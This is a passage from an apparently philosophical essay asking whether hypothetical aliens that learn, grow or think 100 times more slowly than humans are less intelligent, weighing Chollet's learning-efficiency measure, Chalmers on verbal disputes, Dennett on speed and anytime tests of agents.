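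The simplified formula drops the required skill and its value, which are the same for every agent here, and the averages over tasks and curricula. It also drops generalization difficulty (GD), which may differ between them. Repeating the same lessons would not change the alien's GD. But if its extra experience included many more kinds of situation, training would have covered more of what adults have to deal with and left less to generalize, which would lower its GD and therefore its score. Chollet's P cannot exceed 1, but dividing every number in the first row by 30 corrects that without changing how the agents compare.

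The learning-efficiency view gives two answers about the slow-once alien, depending on when the measurement starts, and Chollet's formalism doesn't settle which is right. For simplicity, he assumes that a learner starts each task with only its built-in priors and carries nothing over from earlier tasks, though he says one could extend the definition to lifelong learning. But the slow-once alien did carry something over, because its childhood made it a better learner. Chollet says a test of intelligence should control for knowledge of the world but not for assumptions about how to learn, because those assumptions are part of intelligence. If that also holds for learning strategies an agent acquires, then the alien's long childhood made it more intelligent.

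Efficiency usually describes how something performs now. A car that burned too much petrol until a mechanic fixed it last year is economical today, although its total fuel bill is enormous. Similarly, an alien might have learned inefficiently as a child but learn efficiently as an adult. Anyone who calls that adult less intelligent has to explain why its lifetime average matters more than how it learns now.

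### Chen's objections

Chen finds learning efficiency unsatisfactory as a universal definition of intelligence. One objection is that many studies show children learning better than adults, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. But whether children learn better depends largely on what they are learning. A five-year-old will probably pick up a foreign accent faster than her mother but learn bookkeeping more slowly. The mother's advantage at bookkeeping comes largely from what she already knows, though, and Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge against her, so it may well rank the child higher.

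A defender could accept this. Chen notes that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts, so people do ordinarily give credit for learning. But few would say that a bright five-year-old is more intelligent than her mother, so the objection has some force. It suggests that when people compare minds at different stages of development, they give weight to what each can already do. The alien and the human are both adults, so the objection doesn't directly settle how to rank them, but it does make it harder to believe that intelligence is only learning efficiency.

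Chen also objects that AI systems can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, so the definition would make them far more intelligent than humans. Chen is confusing speed with efficiency. If a machine needs hundreds of thousands of examples to learn a skill that a human can learn from twenty, it gets the lower score, however quickly it learned. Chen describes the definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet says nearly the opposite. He argues that a developer with unlimited data can raise a system's skill by training it on more, and he wants tests that allow only as much practice as a human would get.

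A better objection is that one learner can be faster at first and another faster later. Chen imagines that student A learns quickly until reaching 90% of a subject and then slows down, while student B starts slowly but is faster than A beyond that point. It is unclear which student learns more efficiently. Chollet partly answers this by comparing learners at a fixed level of skill. A would probably reach 80% first, but B may reach 99% first. The ranking then depends on the level chosen, and reasonable people could choose different levels.

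The slow-once alien is an extreme case of the same problem. It learned at a hundredth of the human rate for 2,000 years and has learned at the human rate ever since, so no single number describes how efficiently it learns. The slow-always alien doesn't have this problem, because it learns less efficiently than a human at every level of skill, whatever date we start measuring from.

### Puzzles and program lengths

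To put his definition into practice, Chollet made a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows, on average, about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The puzzles don't require language or schooling, and a typical person can solve most of them without practice.

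Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considers the charge that this approach ties intelligence too closely to one class of abstraction puzzle. A system might do well or badly on ARC just because of its aptitude for such puzzles. Defenders reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for humans, so failing them points to a real gap. Aguilera Briones finds the reply reasonable but says that setting such a strict standard is still a choice. The charge applies more to the test than to the definition, because the formula averages over whatever tasks one chooses, which could include driving and playing the cello.

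The slow-always alien can solve short puzzles like those in ARC as well as any adult human. Chollet treats each puzzle as a new task that the test-taker learns from about three examples. An alien that needs 100 times as much experience for each new skill should need about 300 examples, so it can't both match humans on the puzzles and be slow to learn everything. Its slowness has to be limited to larger skills, those that take a person hours or weeks of practice.

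In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich criticizes Chollet's mathematics. Chollet's quantities depend on the lengths of the shortest programs that do certain things, and those lengths depend on the programming language. Suppose the two lengths that make up GD are 1 and 100 in one language, so that GD is 0.01. If both are a million longer in another language, GD becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1. The same task then seems to need almost nothing but generalization, when in the first language it seemed to need hardly any. As with K in Legg and Hutter's formula, no program can calculate these lengths in general, or even approximate them.

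Gurevich's example is a serious problem for an absolute score, but less of a problem for a comparison between the alien and a human. P and E are each the difference between two lengths, so adding a million to every length doesn't change them. Chollet then divides by the length of the whole solution, which is the same for both agents and so doesn't affect the ratio of their scores. If GD is also the same for both, the human's score is still 67 times the alien's. A real change of language might not lengthen every program by the same amount, in which case the ratio could shift. But one agent still needed 100 times as many lessons, whichever programming language is used.

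Gurevich also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning skills efficiently, although he finds it hard to deny that such learning is a sign of intelligence. He passes on a question from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model describes. One answer is the difference between the two pupils learning Portuguese, a real difference that Carroll had a way to measure. But Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid in different contexts and that he is not offering the "one true" definition. He wanted one that would be useful to people building and testing AI systems. His formula can show that the alien got less out of each lesson than a human does, but concluding that the alien is therefore less intelligent requires a claim about the word's meaning that Chollet declines to make.

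## The view that the question mixes two quantities

Suppose two people disagree about the slow-always alien. One says that it is as intelligent as a human, because it can read a contract and follow a proof as well as anyone. The other says that it is much less intelligent, because it would need 3,000 hours of practice to learn to drive. On the two-quantity view, the first person is describing the alien's ability, which equals a human's, and the second is describing its learning efficiency, which is far lower. The view holds that no further fact settles which of these is "really" intelligence.

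### Two senses of "can"

The distinction is more than two thousand years old. In *De Anima*, a treatise on the soul, Aristotle compares a person who could learn grammar with one who already knows it. The first can do grammar only in the sense of belonging to a species that can learn such things, and still needs teaching. The second can use the knowledge at will unless something prevents it. Likewise, a boy and a grown man can both be generals, but the boy would have to grow up first.

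An adult human and the slow-always alien can both play the cello in Aristotle's first sense before any lessons, and in his second sense after enough of them. His distinction does not separate them at either point, because it leaves out how much teaching each needs to get from the first sense to the second. The two-quantity view requires a measure of that amount.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013), in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*, apply a similar distinction to machines. They note that people usually judge animals, including other humans, by what they could become rather than by what they are. "Potential ability" usually refers to how quickly an agent will attain an ability and how likely it is to do so. A newborn alien might be as likely as a human baby to end up reading contracts, but still have less potential because it will take 100 times as long. Potential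 also depends on upbringing, since training can speed up an animal's development or harm it. If a better tutor could train the alien in 200 years instead of 2,000, the longer time is partly due to its schooling.

If speed is ignored, potential may hardly distinguish one mind from another. *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), a chapter of Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds*, raises this possibility using the universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. If speed doesn't matter, perhaps such a machine could acquire any ability with the right education, and perhaps humans could too, since in a way they are machines of this kind. In that case a human and all four aliens would have the same potential, leaving only their rates of learning to compare.

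### Measuring the second quantity

Ng takes names for the two quantities from linguistics, where a synchronic study describes a language at one moment and a diachronic study follows it through time. An agent's synchronic capability is how many concepts it can handle at a given time, and how well. Its diachronic capability is how well it can move from competence in one set of concepts to competence in a later set. A translator who translates Portuguese contracts this year and must translate Polish ones next year needs both.

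The slow-always alien matches a human in synchronic capability but has less diachronic capability. The slow-once alien's diachronic capability depends on the starting date, as does its score under Chollet's formula. A full description of this alien therefore needs at least three numbers: its present ability, its present learning efficiency, and its learning efficiency in childhood.

People who separate ability from learning can still disagree about which resource to count when measuring learning. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) counts energy instead of lessons and proposes two measures. The first, adaptive reach, is the average chance that an agent achieves its goal across a chosen range of environments. The second, acquisition efficiency, is the amount of useful information an agent gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. Information is useful if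 it helps the agent predict or control things relevant to its goals.

In Djordjevic's worked example, an agent sees two bits in each round. One determines which action will succeed, and the other is noise. One agent learns to store only the useful bit, and a second memorizes all four combinations of bits and the right action for each. After eight rounds of training they are equally accurate, but the memorizer has used 24 units of energy and the other agent 16, so the memorizer's acquisition efficiency is a third lower. Its adaptive reach is also lower when the amount of noise varies, at 0.54 against 1.00. The energy figures rest on Djordjevic's assumption that the memorizer erases three bits a round and the other agent two.

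Djordjevic does not combine the two axes into one score. A fully trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but its adaptive reach may still be high, and Djordjevic does not conclude that it has no intelligence. Counting energy changes how the aliens compare. The slow-growing alien needs no more lessons than a human, so it learns as efficiently per lesson. But if it eats as much each year as a human does, its childhood uses 100 times the energy, which makes its learning a hundredth as efficient per unit of energy.

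### Adding the two together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it is arbitrary to combine the two quantities into a weighted total instead of choosing between them. They understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weigh them. One plausible model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another about equally plausible model might give a very different figure. They say the same of fluid and crystallized intelligence, which are too different to weigh against each other without an arbitrary choice.

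This argument works better for comparing a human with an octopus or a chatbot than with an alien that always learns slowly. Suppose a human scores 100 for ability and 100 for learning, and the alien scores 100 and 1. If the two scores count equally, the human averages 100 and the alien 50.5. If ability counts for nine-tenths, the alien averages 90.1. The human scores higher unless learning is given no weight.

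The alien in this case has exactly a human's abilities, so the slow-always alien ranks below the human if learning gets any weight and equal to the human if it gets none. People who disagree about the case therefore need to agree only on whether learning efficiency is part of what "intelligence" means, not on a scale. The exact weights would matter for a more able alien that scored 200 for ability and 1 for learning. It would be slightly ahead of the human, with 100.5, if the two counted equally, and behind, with 80.6, if ability counted for only two-fifths.

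### Leaving out the word

Disputes of this kind can turn out to be only about the meaning of a word. The philosopher David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they see that "go round" has two meanings. He does go round it if the phrase means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

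Chalmers proposes a test. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, and look for another sentence that they disagree about, where settling that disagreement would help to settle the original one. Two philosophers who argue over whether free will is possible in a world where earlier causes determine everything could stop saying "free will". If they still disagree about whether anyone in such a world would be morally responsible, they have a real disagreement. If they can find no such sentence, the dispute was probably verbal. The test can fail when a language has no other words for the subject, but the aliens are easy to describe without the word "intelligence":

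| Alien | Ability now | Learning efficiency now | Learning efficiency in childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-clock | Human, if it has enough time | Human | Human |
| Slow-growing | Human | Human | Human |
| Slow-once | Human | Human | A hundredth of a human's |
| Slow-always | Human | A hundredth of a human's | A hundredth of a human's |

Both sides can accept every entry, measuring efficiency by experience, and still disagree. If they know only that an alien trained for 2,000 years, one may be picturing the slow-once alien and the other the slow-always alien. They then disagree about how many cello lessons it will need, which they could find out by giving it some. Or they may have a real disagreement about merit rather than intelligence. One may admire a skill less because it took 100 times as much teaching, while the other admires it more because the alien persevered.

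If they agree about all this, one of them may still want to know which column is really intelligence. Chalmers replies that all that remains to find out is how people use the word, or which concept they have in mind when they use it. Hand's observations about how teachers talk are evidence about this. If such evidence showed that "intelligence" in English always means learning efficiency, the person who called the slow-always alien less intelligent would have spoken correctly and the other would have made a mistake about English, but neither would have learned anything new about the alien.

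Chalmers's position is a little weaker than the two-quantity view. He allows that there may be a fact about which quantity "intelligence" refers to, and denies only that anything important about the alien depends on it. He also accepts that words sometimes matter for practical reasons. If someone left money in a will to "the most intelligent applicant", a court would have to choose a meaning. Calling someone unintelligent can also do harm. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, note that twentieth-century eugenicists used early mental tests to oppress ethnic minorities and other marginalized groups. They, too, think that the intuitive notion of intelligence may not refer to a single capability.

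Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that when a dispute is merely verbal, it would seem right to declare it over. But people who need to compare minds still have to decide what to measure.

### Choosing a quantity for a purpose

Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers observes that Ishmael and the biologist Linnaeus may disagree only about the word "fish". Yet zoologists had good reason to stop counting whales as fish, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the same example to explain this kind of reason.

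In Chen's account, explication is Carnap's term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that scientists can use. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, simple, and fruitful, which means useful for stating general laws. Zoologists, for example, gave up some similarity to the everyday concept of fish to get a more fruitful one. Carnap thought it made sense to ask whether an explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, but not whether it is right or wrong.

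Sometimes the best way to make a concept precise is to split it. Carnap found that people who argued over the definition of probability mostly had one of two concepts in mind: the degree to which evidence confirms a claim, or the frequency with which something happens in the long run. The probability that a suspect committed a particular burglary is the first kind, and the probability of throwing a six is usually the second. He named them probability₁ and probability₂, and held that no broader concept covers both. A defender of the two-quantity view can treat intelligence the same way.

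Chen uses Carnap's method but looks for a single definition, partly because using one word for two concepts causes misunderstandings. Chen prefers a definition that combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions. But the slow-always alien predicts as well as a human about things it knows, and for a long time will predict worse about things it is still learning, so this definition still involves the same two quantities.

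Whether present ability or learning efficiency is the more useful measure depends on what one wants to know. Suppose a firm hires the slow-always alien to translate contracts, and a person needs 40 hours to learn each new version of the firm's software. The alien needs 4,000 hours, or about two working years. If the software changes every twenty years, the alien loses a tenth of its time and may still be worth hiring for its present ability. If it changes every two years, the alien never translates anything. Ng likewise values learning and efficiency for what they contribute to an agent's capabilities, and that contribution depends partly on how often the agent's tasks change.

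Someone who pays for a newborn alien's schooling needs to know its learning efficiency in childhood. The abilities of adults of its species show what the schooling will achieve, but not how much it will cost. A school that charges by the lesson would charge 100 times the human fee for a slow-once child, but only the human fee for a slow-growing one. Feeding the slow-growing child for 2,000 years would be a separate expense. An employer who hires the slow-once alien as an adult has no reason to care about the school fees.

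To predict how the slow-always alien will handle a new danger, we may need either quantity, depending on the danger. If its office catches fire, it can use what it already knows and should get out as well as a human would. But suppose it moves to an island where a person needs 50 crossings to learn to handle a boat in the local currents and the alien needs 5,000. If each crossing by a learner carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of drowning, the person has about a 95% chance of surviving long enough to learn, and the alien has less than a 1% chance.

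### One trait or two

In everyday life, people don't usually separate the two quantities. If a new colleague learns the filing system in a morning and notices that a supplier's offer is too good to be true, both look like signs of one trait. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition, which Chen criticizes as imprecise, also combines them, describing intelligence as the ability "to understand and learn well" and to form reasoned judgments.

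The best objection to the two-quantity view is that splitting intelligence may be like splitting temperature into one quantity that melts butter and another that makes mercury rise in a tube. Both effects depend on the motion of molecules, so one concept covers them. Chalmers's test does not refute this objection, because the objection is about what causes quick learning and good judgment, not about the meaning of a word. Chalmers accepts that a single property may sometimes play every role people associate with a term, though he suspects this is rare.

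But two traits that go together in humans may not go together in an alien. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues make a similar point about IQ tests in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*. The tests measure a few narrow abilities, and testers assume that these reflect a person's abilities across a broad set of tasks, which may not be true of non-humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that skill at such puzzles correlates, at best, with one type of cognitive capacity in one species.

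The two quantities are like mass and weight. A shopkeeper on Earth can ignore the difference, because a bag of flour that weighs twice as much makes twice as many loaves. On the Moon, the same bag weighs a sixth as much but makes just as many loaves. A baker there would want to know its mass, while someone lifting it would want to know its weight.

A critic could answer that good judgment, in any mind, depends on whatever makes learning quick. If so, the slow-always alien is impossible, so there is nothing to rank. If the alien is possible, good judgment does not require quick learning, and we can infer little about how fast the alien will learn from how well it judges. The slow-once alien doesn't raise this difficulty, because it now learns as quickly and judges as well as a human. Even someone who thinks both abilities come from a single trait has no reason to say it has less of that trait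 than a human.

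## Whether speed of thought counts

The slow-clock alien seems to match a human in ability and learning efficiency, but it thinks 100 times more slowly. A problem that takes a human an hour takes the alien 100 hours, or just over four days without a break. If the problem is to prove a theorem and there is no deadline, the alien and the human produce the same proof.

A time limit would change the alien's score. Suppose a test allows 40 minutes for 40 puzzles, and a typical adult spends a minute on each and gets 30 right. Without the limit, the alien also gets 30 right, but takes nearly three days. With the limit, it runs out of time on the first puzzle.

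Legg and Hutter's formula works like the untimed test, because the environment waits for the agent to act, however long that takes. An environment could instead carry on while the agent is thinking, but then someone has to decide how fast it runs. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) points out that it could send an observation every nanosecond or every thousand years, and that choosing a few seconds seems to be a way of suiting humans. A human would be as helpless as the alien if observations came every nanosecond, while the alien would have all the time it needed if they came every thousand years.

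### Minds too slow for their surroundings

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Dennett (1987) argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. If a creature can't work out what is changing around it in time to look after itself, he says, it is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain. One of his examples is a brain in a two-dimensional world, where nerves can't pass over one another but signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. Such a brain could in principle be as richly connected as ours, but the waiting would slow it down.

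Dennett adds that only relative speed matters. If everything important in the universe happened 100 times more slowly (coincidentally the alien's ratio), a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He says the slowed mind would be "worse than moronic" in our universe.

Suppose a human driver takes a second and a half to notice an obstacle and brake. At 20 miles an hour, the car covers about 13 metres in that time. The alien takes two and a half minutes, so at the same speed its car would cover more than a kilometre. To cover only 13 metres, the alien would have to drive at a fifth of a mile an hour. It would then be safe on an empty road, but not at a junction where everyone else is driving at the usual speed.

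Dennett also imagines two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times more slowly. He pictures the slow one as beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but the slow one would need about 35 days to produce a reply that takes the fast one three seconds, and only the fast one could steer a body through the real world. He says we may therefore call the fast one a mind but not the slow one.

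This is a good argument that the slow-clock alien would cope badly on Earth, but a less convincing one that the alien is unintelligent. Dennett himself says that if electronic computers turned out to be too slow to act as minds in our world, researchers could still have used them to discover the essence of mentality. The failure would be one of engineering. And if intelligence depends on keeping up with one's surroundings, the alien would become less intelligent by travelling from a slow planet to Earth and recover by going home, although nothing in its brain had changed. Some properties do depend on surroundings, such as whether a coat is warm enough, but people don't usually think of intelligence that way.

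Slow answers are also poor evidence of slow thought. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through a machine. Conventional tests would have rated him badly, but that was no reason to deny his intelligence. Hawking was slow to express his thoughts, whereas the alien's thoughts themselves are slow. Dennett raises a closer case when he asks whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or have normal brains that are terribly slowed down. He doesn't answer, and he notes that the condition is equally crippling either way, but the question makes sense only if being slowed down is different from being demented.

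### Dividing by the resources used

Another argument for counting speed is that a definition of intelligence has to take some account of the resources an agent uses. In *Optimization* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first measures an agent's "optimization power", which is how unlikely it would be to do at least as well by chance, judged by the agent's own preferences. If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power, because a million is about 2 to the 20th power. Yudkowsky then divides by the resources the agent used, so that intelligence is efficient optimization.

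He needs the division because some very stupid methods get excellent results. A machine that tries all million combinations of a safe's six-digit code is certain to open it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe make a similar point about definitions that ignore time. If exhaustive search counts as intelligence, building an intelligent system seems much easier than it is.

But time may be the wrong resource to count. Suppose a human who knows the safe's owner guesses the code on the tenth try, after a minute's thought. The alien has the same ideas in the same order but takes 100 minutes. The machine tries 100,000 codes a second.

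| Who opens the safe | Attempts | Time | Bits per minute | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 1 minute | 20 | 2 |
| Slow-clock alien | 10 | 100 minutes | 0.2 | 2 |
| Machine trying every code | 500,000 on average | 5 seconds | 240 | 0.00004 |

The machine scores 12 times as high as the human when intelligence is measured per minute, although it has no information about the owner and no way to tell which codes are more likely. Measured per attempt, the human and the alien tie, and the machine scores far below both. Counting attempts therefore does what dividing by time was meant to do, and it gives no reason to rate the alien below the human.

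Yudkowsky's main example also involves more than time. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because engineers use far less time and material. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he says that evolution has had 3.85 billion years and about 10^44 experiments, and that human engineers given the same resources would produce far better designs. Evolution is wasteful because it learns so little from each trial, whereas the slow-clock alien learns as much from a trial as a human does.

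In the same essay, Yudkowsky reports the economist Robin Hanson's objection that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and he largely agrees. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably better designed, because an 80-bit target is much harder to hit. He admits that the division is "handwaving" and that he may have to settle for an ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That ordering still depends on which resource is held equal, since the human outranks the alien if both get the same number of hours, but they tie if both get the same number of mental steps.

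A third measure builds speed in from the start. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, proposed a "Sentience Quotient" for comparing any minds in the universe:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

Here I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms. A human neuron weighs about 10^−10 kg and handles at least 1,000 bits a second, which gives humans a quotient of +13. A Venus flytrap counts two touches before it snaps shut, which amounts to a peak of about one bit a second. The plant weighs up to 100 grams, so its quotient is +1. The Cray I, a supercomputer of the 1970s, gets +9. Freitas puts the lowest possible value at −70 and the highest at +50.

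With a human-sized brain, the slow-clock alien would score +11, because being 100 times slower takes off two points. That is a tiny difference on a 120-point scale, but honeybees score about the same as humans, so the alien could rank below a honeybee even though it can understand a contract. It would also regain the two points if its brain weighed 100 times less, though the lower weight would have nothing to do with how well it thinks. Freitas says that the quotient marks only a brain's maximum potential, and that a badly programmed brain with a high quotient could still be very stupid.

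### A fast dog and a slow human

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. At 100 times the normal rate, a dog would get through a thousand years of experience in ten. Vinge doubted that those years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

The fast dog example shows that speed isn't enough for human intelligence, though it may still be necessary. Dennett could accept this, since he thinks a mind needs both the right program and enough speed to use it. But the example also suggests that a dog and a human differ mostly in something other than speed. If so, a human mind running slowly still has whatever the fast dog lacks.

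In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between speed and quality. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, while a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. A mind 10,000 times as fast as ours might write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In Bostrom's terms, the slow-clock alien has human quality but a hundredth of human speed, so it would need 400 years to write a thesis that takes a human four.

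These terms describe the alien well, but they don't separate speed from intelligence, because Bostrom treats both kinds as forms of superintelligence. If running a human mind much faster makes it superintelligent, running one much more slowly should presumably make it less intelligent. One could reply that a very fast mind is called superintelligent because of what it could accomplish, which is different from being intelligent. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, because Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had armies and police to carry out his wishes. Speed can also make up for mediocre ideas, but the comparison is not exact, because an army is outside the person who commands it and speed is a feature of the thinking itself.

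The science-fiction writer Greg Egan goes further than Bostrom and suggests that, beyond a certain threshold, minds differ only in speed and memory. He compares minds to computers. Once a machine can perform a few basic operations, it can run any program another computer can, given enough memory and time. Egan says his 1988 home computer could do what his 2008 one did, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He thinks a human with enough patience and a very large notebook could likewise come to understand whatever a billion-year-old alien knows.

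Critics reply that nobody has proved that universal learners exist, whereas mathematicians have proved that universal computers do. Some adults never master decimals, however long they study, so it is hard to say who has passed the threshold. Differences in amount may also lead to differences in kind. Someone who could master every science at once might notice connections that specialists miss, and a notebook would be a poor substitute for having all that knowledge in mind.

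These doubts concern minds that surpass ours, and the slow-clock alien doesn't. By stipulation, it can reach every conclusion a human can. But Egan makes an exception to his analogy because the old computer could not respond to outside events in real time, and the alien has the same shortcoming. If astronomers find that an asteroid will hit in a year, humans have a year to think of a defence, and the alien has the equivalent of less than four days.

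### A test for agents of any speed

A test for both fast and slow minds needs a rule for combining speed with accuracy, and such rules are easy to exploit. Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, imagines students who do as many exercises as they can in half an hour. One gets 10 right out of 15, another gets 18 out of 42, and a third gets 4 out of 5. A fourth guesses at random and gets 50 right out of 5,000. The guesser wins if the score is the total number right, while the slow third student wins if it is the average. Hernández-Orallo says that no formula for combining the two is valid for all tasks and agents, and that any score which keeps rising with speed will favour some very fast agent that is nearly always wrong.

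In his solution, rewards run from −1 to 1, and the tester chooses environments in which random actions earn zero on average. The score is the average reward, so a guesser gains nothing by guessing faster. An agent could still guess until its average happens to be good and then stop. To prevent this, the test gradually ignores an idle agent's latest results. If an agent acts 20 times in ten minutes and then does nothing, only its first 10 actions count after 20 minutes, and only its first 2 after 100 minutes.

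Hernández-Orallo and Dowe build this scoring into an "anytime test", which the examiner can stop at any time and still get an estimate. They don't know in advance whether the agent thinks in microseconds or hours, so the first round lasts one microsecond and uses the simplest possible environment. Each later round lasts 50% longer than the one before. The environments get harder when the agent earns a positive reward and easier when it earns a negative one. The final score is the average over all the rounds, including the early ones that ended before a slow agent could do anything.

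Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example of a relatively slow intelligent agent is a human, who would score zero if the test stopped after a few microseconds. To compare humans roughly with the alien, suppose that a human needs rounds of at least 10 seconds to do anything useful, that the alien needs rounds of at least 1,000 seconds, and that each earns an average reward of 0.5 in every round that is long enough.

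| Test stops after | Rounds completed | Rounds long enough for the human | Rounds long enough for the alien | Human's score | Alien's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 52 | 12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 30 days | 68 | 28 | 16 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 100 years | 86 | 46 | 34 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The rounds grow so quickly that the difference in speed between the human and the alien amounts to only 12 rounds, so the alien is always 12 rounds behind. That gap matters a great deal in an hour-long test, but less and less as the test continues. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that, in general, the longer the test runs, the less speed affects the score. With unlimited time, the two scores would become equal.

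They also offer a second version, which limits the number of actions in each round instead of the time. The alien ties with the human on this version, though the examiner has to wait 100 times longer for the result. The two versions reflect their uncertainty. They find it odd to call a very slow agent as intelligent as a very quick one, and they think an agent seems more adaptable if it can produce a reasonable action soon and improve it later. But they accept that many hard problems would defeat a dull agent even with unlimited time. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, they concede that a prototype, which rewarded agents for handling both complexity and speed, did not measure intelligence properly.

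### Quick people and clever people

Psychologists have studied whether people who think faster are more intelligent. They measure speed with tasks so simple that nearly everyone can do them, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, or saying which of two lines is longer after seeing them for a fraction of a second. In 2008 Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 such studies, with more than 50,000 participants. People with higher intelligence scores tended to take less time, and the average correlation between score and time was about −0.24.

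This connection is real but weak. With a correlation of this size, the quicker of two people picked at random has the higher intelligence score about 58% of the time. Part of the connection may come from the tests themselves because, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note, people usually take IQ tests under a time limit, which rewards speed.

In 2023 the neuroscientist Michael Schirner and colleagues examined data from 650 people who had worked through puzzles of increasing difficulty. People with higher intelligence scores were faster on the easy puzzles but slower on the hard ones. The team also simulated each person's brain network on a computer. When activity in different brain regions was less synchronized, the model made decisions sooner but tended to base them on too little evidence. Being good at hard problems therefore seems to depend partly on not answering too soon.

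We can't infer much from either result about a mind that is 100 times slower than ours. The people in these studies differed far less in speed. Also, the high scorers who took longer over hard puzzles were probably doing more thinking, whereas the alien takes longer to do the same amount.

Speed may also help people for a reason that would not apply to the alien. A person doing mental arithmetic has to use each intermediate result before forgetting it, so someone who calculates faster can manage longer sums. If the alien thought 100 times more slowly but forgot at the human rate, it would forget the beginning of a sentence before reaching the end, so it could not have human abilities. Its memories must therefore also fade 100 times more slowly. It could then manage sums as long as a human can, and a correlation between speed and intelligence that exists in people because of forgetting would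 not be evidence about the alien.

### Three kinds of slowness

People call a child slow for different reasons. If a school admitted a slow-clock child, a slow-growing child and a slow-always child, then after a century all three would be roughly where a human child is at age one, and their school reports might look much the same.

A teacher could later tell the three children apart by timing them on a sum they already know how to do and teaching them a new card game. Only the slow-clock child would be slow at the sum, and only the slow-always child would need to play extra hands to learn the game. The slow-growing child would do both at the normal rate, but it couldn't follow algebra, however much it was taught, until its brain had matured, which may take another few centuries. The children differ in how fast they think, how much they learn per lesson and how fast they grow up, and Chollet's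 measure captures only how much they learn per lesson.

Thinking faster can make up for learning inefficiently, but only for some skills. If the slow-always alien's brain ran 100 times faster, it could learn chess as quickly as a human by playing against itself in its head, because it would finish 100 games in the time a human plays one. It still could not learn to drive in 30 hours, because thinking faster would not help it cover its practice miles any sooner.

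The same operation would do far more for the slow-clock alien. With its brain running at the human rate, it would pass the timed test, catch a ball and learn to drive in 30 hours. Its childhood would still have lasted 2,000 years, but it would now think and learn just as a human does. A slow-clock alien that came into existence this morning as an adult would have had no training, but it would still need four days for the one-hour problem. So if its slowness makes it less intelligent, that is because of how it thinks now, not because its training took so long.

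## What counts as training, and in what units

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, according to Patel (2026) in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, but also brings about 16 years' experience of how things move. At 16 waking hours a day, those years come to about 93,000 hours. Counting from birth instead of the first driving lesson makes the training nearly 5,000 times longer, whereas the alien's training is only 100 times longer than a human's. The choice of starting point and unit can therefore change whose training counts as longer.

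### Years, experience and share of life

All four aliens trained for 100 times as many years as a human, but only the slow-once and slow-always aliens had 100 times as much experience during training. If the aliens live for 20,000 years, their 2,000 years of training take up 10% of their lives, while a human who trains for 20 years and lives to 80 spends 25% of their life training.

Share of life is a sensible unit for deciding whether training is worthwhile. The alien gets nine adult years for each year of training, and the human gets three. Patel imagines a person with a strange learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent programmer. That person would reach retirement age with most of the reading still to do. An AI company can justify training a model this way because it can then use what the model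 learned in billions of sessions.

But the share of life spent training is a poor measure of intelligence, because it changes whenever the lifespan does. If a disease shortened the alien's life to 4,000 years, training would take up half of it, although the alien would learn exactly as before. If medicine kept people alive to 200, the human share would fall to 10%, although children would be no quicker at arithmetic.

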